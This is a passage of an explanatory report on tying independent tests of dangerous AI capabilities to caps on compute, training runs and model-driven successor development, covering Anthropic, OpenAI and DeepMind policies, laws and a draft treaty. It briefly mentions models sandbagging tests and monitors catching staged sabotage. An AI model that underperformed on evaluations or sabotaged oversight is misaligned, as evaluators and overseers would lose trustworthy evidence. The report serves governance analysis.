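# Linking independent tests of dangerous AI capabilities to limits on compute, training runs and the use of models to build successors

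## What is tested, what is limited, and how the two can be linked

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached. The few companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test each one for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have considered using the results of these tests, preferably run by testers outside the company, to decide how much computing power a developer may use, when it may start training its next model, or whether it may use its current model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included auditing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI self-improvement among the five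 elements of a law he would like to see.

### How a frontier model is made

Development begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and other data, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts each next piece of text well. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats this stage as the source of a model's new abilities, which nobody can forecast in detail. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

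A pretrained model is much better at continuing text than at following instructions, so developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI says this later training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, though it acknowledges that newer methods blur the line between the stages.

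Testing goes on throughout development, but early results can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a test on an early-stage model may reveal little before later training has made the model usable. Once a model works, the company's own staff usually get it first, and customers or the public get it later, if at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it.

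People once did all of this work. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes how data scientists work on theory, programmers turn the theory into code, systems engineers scale up small experiments, other staff find or generate training data, and safety teams check the results. Existing models now help with much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that chatbots supplied short snippets of code from 2023, agents began writing entire files from 2025, and agents now run code and pass hours of work to other agents.

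By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Anthropic admits that counting code overstates Claude's contribution, since more code is not better code. The share of work that Claude leads is more informative. In September 2026 Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude had some part in more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development and led 26 per cent of it.

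This trend would end in a model that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. No company has reached that point, but a partial loop already exists because models now write code for the systems that train and test later models.

### Dangerous-capability assessments

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated computer attacks, and autonomous AI research. Testers start from a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about, and usually write it with specialists in the field.

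The least demanding method compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer may stop testing. If it scores higher, testers can look for a bottleneck, meaning a step that specialists believe holds attackers back. For example, if most amateurs fail because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide an amateur through laboratory procedures. The most demanding method simulates a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous sequence, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds.

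A model that completes a test task has the ability being tested, but failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks it. The testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may have refused the task or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A rule that imposes no limits on a developer when its model fails the test is therefore reliable only if the testers tried hard to elicit the ability.

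AI research differs from the other capabilities on the list because its danger is indirect. If a model found better training methods, more capable models would arrive sooner, with whatever other abilities they turn out to have, and researchers might understand less about how those models were developed.

### What makes a tester independent

A tester from a separate organisation can still work on the developer's terms. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier companies largely control what testers assess, who tests, who pays and what the public can read.

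The most obvious problem is that a company that pays for an evaluation gives the evaluator a reason to please it. An unpaid evaluator has a similar reason if it depends on the company to invite it back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms of engagement keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that staff observe a cooling-off period before moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator entirely, through a fund with its own administrator.

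To choose the tests, they would have the evaluator write a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the exact version of the model, the methods and the evidence needed. An oversight body would check that the requests are proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material. Once a limit depends on the result, the rule has to state what happens when the evaluator cannot reach a conclusion. If nothing happens, withholding evidence becomes the developer's easiest way to avoid the limit.

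Evaluators' access varies widely. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that this is not enough for many rigorous audits. Fuller access includes training records, versions of the model without its safeguards, internal logs and interviews with staff. An embedded evaluator has even more, with continuing access close to an employee's.

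A developer may also limit what an independent tester publishes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

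The worry about a roadmap is reasonable, because evidence about what accelerates AI development is useful for accelerating it, whoever does the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest publishing in tiers. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, regulators and courts would see it where the company has to correct something, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. This is probably adequate for a rule that links tests to limits, provided that whoever imposes the limit sees the full report.

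### Three things to limit

Compute, the computing power that a developer uses, comes in countable units. A rule can cap the total, or it can leave the total alone and govern how the developer divides it. Anthropic calculated that in one week of July 2026 about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as Infobae reported. A rule that demanded, say, 20 per cent would slow the rest of the research without taking away a single chip. (It would also give every developer a motive to describe more of its work as safety.)

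A limit on a training run applies to that run alone and can cap its size or delay its start. Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Restrictions can also apply to how a developer uses a finished model. In the example from the same month, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. In principle, the company could sell the model to the public on the first of those days. Deciding which uses count is hard, because an engineer who has the model repair a security flaw in the company's training software may also make the next training run go better.

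The three limits differ in when tests can inform them. A developer has to decide the size and date of a training run before the new model exists, so the evidence must come from the previous model or from forecasts. A restriction on using a model to build successors can be set after that model has been tested.

### Limits on release and limits on development

Rules for products usually apply when a product reaches the market, which can be too late for AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, where they often have fewer restrictions than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, read the company's private code and launch training runs. They call internal deployment "upstream" of release because what a company does with its best model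 today affects which models it can sell later, and how soon.

A US bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would oblige developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for years without violating the ban. California and New York require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. Both states also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

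METR found that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, with training runs that finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A ban on releasing them would not have changed their role in the research. It might even have freed computing power for that research, since an unreleased model needs no chips to serve customers.

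Limits on development pose a separate difficulty because internal use has no launch date. Staff try a model out, come to rely on it, connect it to more tools and retrain it on the company's code. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes a little every day in February. The company judges each change too small to report, but by March the assessment no longer describes the system.

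### The parts of a linked rule

A rule that ties tests to limits needs a measurement, a trigger (the result at which the rule takes effect), a limit, and a condition for lifting that limit. Here is an invented one:

Before a developer uses a new model in its own research, an independent evaluator measures what share of a fixed set of AI research tasks the model completes without human help. If the share exceeds 50 per cent, the developer may not use the model to design, code, train or test a successor. The restriction ends when the evaluator confirms that the developer's monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts.

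The measurement is the share of tasks completed, and the trigger is 50 per cent. The limit applies to use of the model, not to the developer's compute or its other training runs. A model that completes 60 per cent of the tasks will not get worse at them, so a restriction that lasted until the score fell would never end. The condition for lifting the limit therefore has to concern something that can improve, which is the developer's control over the model. A waiting period avoids the problem because it ends on a set date, even if nobody has learned anything by then.

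Two general measures often come up as alternatives to dangerous-capability assessments, but developers and researchers dispute the merits of both.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI measures this loss on its own code and calls it log-perplexity. The company reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

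A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, into one number. The method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so analysts can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trace it to Ho and colleagues. On the index from the research group Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154.

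OpenAI's post proposes a link of this form. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity, alongside other measurements, and commit not to go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. The agreed level would be both the trigger and the limit, and reaching the milestone would lift it. One possible milestone OpenAI suggests is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI did not say what the first limit should be.

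## 2023 to February 2026: Tests and compute as triggers in company policies and laws

In the autumn of 2023, governments and companies began to connect compute with tests. Governments used compute to decide which developers had to test their models or report on them, while companies used test results to decide whether they could train larger models.

### Compute thresholds in law

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training run, the results of their safety tests and the steps they took to protect the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not limit training. President Donald Trump rescinded it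 in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it.

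Developers can estimate in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

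Compute can serve as a first filter because developers can estimate it when they plan a training run, before there is a model to test. Outsiders can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and only a few companies can pay for the largest, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms the cost of testing. But compute is a poor measure of any particular danger. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses, depending on their training data. It therefore makes more sense to use compute to decide which models to test than to use it in place of testing.

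### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing an idea they called responsible scaling, in which a company would state in advance which abilities its safeguards could not handle, test for them, and stop if it found them. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards did not keep pace with scaling. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the approach, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

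The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level might offer some information about biological weapons beyond what a search engine finds, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would complete half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

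Anthropic tied the timing of its tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for the same result, each unit counts as two. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because later training and better tools can improve a model without another large run.

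Testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute depended on a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so that the test triggers at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, and the next test would come at 396, well past the trigger but still short of 600. If the buffer were only threefold, the danger would begin at 300 units, and the model would pass that point before its next test.

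Anthropic's response to a trigger depended on whether the protections for the next level were ready. If they were, it would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious, staff could write a new one, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and built the "containment measures" for it, chiefly security against theft. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

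The first company policy already had a measurement, a trigger, a limit and a condition for lifting the limit, but it had no independent judge. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals on the tests for autonomy but interpreted the results itself. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

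After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict a buffer with any confidence using its methods. The three-day delay was minor, but without the buffer, testing at fourfold intervals guarantees nothing about how close a model will be to danger at the next test.

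Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) kept the fourfold interval but extended the three months to six. It dropped the sixfold figure and replaced the fixed tests with a broader duty to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold.

### The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI initially rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or further develop one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned a response for each. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind could pause development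 or deployment or take other precautions, which gave it more discretion than OpenAI or Anthropic had allowed themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum identifies another difference among such frameworks. Some list the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches a given capability, while others call for a second assessment of the remaining risk after the safeguards are in place. A list is easier for an outsider to check, but it may become outdated before anyone needs it.

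OpenAI planned to test its models every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic every time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind every time it grew sixfold. No experiment had shown which interval was right.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It reduced the four grades to two, high and critical, dropped persuasion from the areas it tracked most closely, and gave AI self-improvement its own category. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

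### Automated AI research becomes a threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned automated research only in a guess about what ASL-4 might include. The worry was theft, because the weights of such a model would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". By October 2024 the company was also worried about its own use of such models. Its policy that month set a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or that could make effective compute grow dramatically faster. The stated danger was that AI development would become too fast and unpredictable.

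Neither ability is easy to test directly, so Anthropic first checked whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it could not, the company would consider the model safely below the threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. "AI R&D-4" covers the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, and "AI R&D-5" covers the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of growth in one year. The company estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after pretraining had added a factor of 3, which together make about 35 times a year. Two years of this growth is 35 × 35,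 which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 times.

The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 2, yearly growth would have been about 24 times and the threshold about 550 times. A company near the threshold could therefore judge the same year of progress to be above or below it, depending on which estimate of past growth it used.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required security strong enough to stop most non-state thieves. It also required an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least the next security standard, which was meant to stop states. If the security for AI R&D-4 was not ready and temporary measures were not enough, the company would pause training of any model of equal or greater ability. Once the safeguards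 were in place, staff could use the model for research without limit.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model would reach the high level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It would reach the critical level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave a tripled pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its first level. The 2025 revision described that level as AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and set a separate level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

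Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" meant progress at twice the old rate, while OpenAI's "critical" level meant roughly five times. Anyone writing an industry-wide rule would have to choose among these thresholds, and the choice could determine whether the rule took effect in one year or the next.

### The dispute of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, although its tests had not established that the model needed them. Since October 2024, the company's policy had required it to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger.

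After the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic now had a model under ASL-3 protections but had not published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards rather than kinds of model. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the warning tests.

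In March 2025, Anthropic recorded in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to maintain the promise, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and defining each level in advance would add "unnecessary complexity". It had therefore disclosed the change about two months before the release, but few people read the changelog. Anthropic had also written down some of the next thresholds, but not the safeguards they would require. It expected the higher threshold for biological weapons to require ASL-4 protections and left the details of those protections to a future update.

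Days before the release, Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered threats from employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. The company argued that theft by a few insiders added little to the risks in question. That may be true, but Anthropic narrowed the safeguard just before it first applied, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

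### February 2026: Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for matching an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

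Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves the strict requirements to the industry list, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also drops the earlier promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready.

The main argument was that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. This reasoning was not entirely new, since a footnote in the 2025 policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

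In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Claude now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, US government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard, aimed at the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

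Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, and said this would have defeated the purpose.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to the company binding itself in advance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else would make this commitment if Anthropic could not.

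The argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by only one of several evenly matched companies would probably gain little time. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By its own account, the change was that governments had not acted as it hoped and the next safeguards looked very hard to build. A promise to stop when safeguards are not ready matters most in that situation. The critics have the stronger argument about what voluntary promises are worth, even if pausing alone would have been unwise.

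Ambiguous tests are a more awkward problem for linking tests to limits, because the problem would remain even if a government imposed the rule. The 2025 policy required extra safeguards by default when results were inconclusive. Anthropic used this default successfully for Opus 4, at a capability level where the safeguards were practical. At a level where nobody knows how to build the safeguards, the same default could stop development indefinitely because of an inconclusive test.

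Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the case that worried the company most. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

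Anthropic replaced the old trigger with a promise of a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their view of its reasoning. This gave independent evaluators a more definite role than they had in 2023, but no power over whether Anthropic proceeds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide that, though the board and the Trust must also approve going ahead if the justification relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

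### The rules in force in December 2026

No federal statute has replaced Biden's order. The European compute threshold of 10^25 still stands, and its duties to notify, test and report have been in force since August 2025. California uses a threshold of 10^26 to help decide which developers its law covers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the European rules and for the laws in California and New York. None of these rules or laws requires a developer to stop training when its model reaches a particular test score. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

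The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July 2026. It sets two alternative conditions for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The old test concerned one entry-level researcher, so this condition is much harder to meet.

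The second condition is still called "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period of progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling. Version 3.0 described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic now rules out that reading because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In its example, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

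The rule now also covers expected progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November on the basis of future models. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed it.

At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development that AI systems search for problems, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It does not cap compute, delay a training run or restrict the use of a model to build its successor. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering a further revision to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

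## 2025 and 2026: Proposed caps on training compute, and why a fixed cap weakens

The early company policies and laws used compute to decide which models a developer had to test, and when. Other proposals would cap compute directly, so that nobody could train a model with more than a set number of operations, whatever the tests showed. The most detailed is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. They would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

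### The thresholds in the draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the treaty and invite other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and allow smaller runs without approval.

The ban starts below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Many of their developers have published the weights, so no treaty could stop people from running these models. To keep people from making them much more capable, the draft also bans more than 10^23 operations of further training on any model that predates the agreement. Reinforcement learning counts towards all of these limits, so a developer could not escape them by moving work out of pretraining.

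For a run in the monitored range, the developer would give the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and would hand over copies of the partly trained model on request. The technical body could permit runs above 10^24 for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

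### Finding the chips and checking their use

The thresholds are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

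Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitored range but would find it impractical to reach the banned one.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Two or three companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

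Once the chips are in place, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the operator described it accurately. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so a cluster with slow connections can serve users but is of little use for training a large model. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

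Scher and colleagues say that a site with more than 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

The draft also has a gap that has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote it. Checking that nobody is training a large model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research on better training methods. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this gap to matter much. About a year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues warn would require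 more invasive inspections.

### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they include a ban because a limit on compute alone lets developers make progress through better methods. The restrictions cover improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into a controlled class, which governments would monitor, and a banned class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

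Enforcement would depend on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. Officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research.

This is the hardest part of the draft to accept and probably the hardest to enforce, since a new training method can fit in a short document and is easier to hide than a data centre. But the argument for including it is sound. The transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, and inspectors might have little warning of the next such invention.

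### The role of tests in the draft

Capability tests have a small place in the draft treaty. If monitoring of an approved run showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considered them safe. Evaluators would also test models from the monitored range, partly to learn whether training methods were improving despite the research ban. The technical body could use the results to propose new thresholds.

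No test result would change a threshold automatically. The head of the technical body could change one immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would each hold a veto on that council, so either could restore an earlier, higher cap by withholding its consent.

Lifting the restrictions altogether would depend on much broader evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest that researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that experts would need to agree that the methods work. They think this could take decades.

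### Aguirre's higher caps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the level at which the draft treaty would ban it, and capping the running of a model at 10^20 operations per second. Below these caps, a developer's obligations would depend on assessments of how autonomous, general and capable its system is, with the strictest requirements for systems that are strong in all three respects.

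The cap on running a model covers something the draft treaty largely leaves alone, but 10^20 operations per second is a high limit. Running an ordinary language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Within the cap, a model with 400 billion parameters could in principle produce 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million copies each working at 50 tokens a second. The cap would hardly restrict a developer that wanted to use such a model to design its successor.

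The two proposals differ because Aguirre wants to allow powerful AI tools while preventing superintelligence, whereas Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin. They want this margin because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

### The case for capping compute

Compute suits a cap, as it suits a first filter, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. The number of operations used to train a model stays the same even if the model underperforms on a test. Inspectors can also agree on the size of a training run while disagreeing about whether the model is dangerous.

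The largest runs are also hard to conceal. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A company would have to divert a large part of its hardware from customers and experiments for months, and many people would know about it.

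Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, a limit that left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have. The comparison is flawed because a training run of 10^26 operations produces a better model every year, whereas the power of a 150-kiloton explosion doesn't change.

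### How fast a fixed cap weakens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. It compared models from different dates, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 operations today. At this rate, after one year a run at the cap would achieve as much as 6 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. After two years it would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^27. To keep the best legal model no more capable than today's, the government would have to divide the cap by 36 over those two years, to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

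The sixfold figure is uncertain. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain a year. Its margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months, or from a gain of about 5.3 times a year down to 1.8. Scher and colleagues rely on the threefold figure. Because the gains multiply, the choice of estimate makes a large difference within two years:

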